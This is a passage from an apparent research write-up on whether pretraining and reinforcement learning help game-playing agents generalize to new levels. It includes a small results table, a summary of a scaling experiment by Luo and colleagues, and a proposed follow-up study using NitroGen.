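| Random weights | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Pretrained | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% |

The pretrained agent plays new levels better and has a smaller generalization gap, but this advantage comes from what it could do before reinforcement learning. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new levels almost equally in both cases, at 0.3 / 0.8 and 0.2 / 0.5. Results like these would support the claim that pretrained models generalize better, but would count against the claim that gains from reinforcement learning carry over better in them. Repeating the calculation on a different game would test whether the gains carry over to other games, and counting invalid replies separately would keep better formatting from being mistaken for better play.

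Luo and colleagues summarize an experiment that separates some of these factors by varying the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and model size across 120 versions of further pretraining on games. More data improved play in the worlds the model had trained on. More variety helped in related worlds but did little in distant ones. Early in training, the models seemed to learn how to operate games in general, which helped in almost all worlds. Later gains were limited to familiar and related worlds. These results are evidence that variety has a separate effect, but the experiment did not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

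NitroGen would be a practical place to start, because its weights are public and Magne and colleagues have already trained matching networks with and without pretraining. They would need to train both networks with reinforcement learning on a limited set of generated levels, then test them on levels from new seeds.
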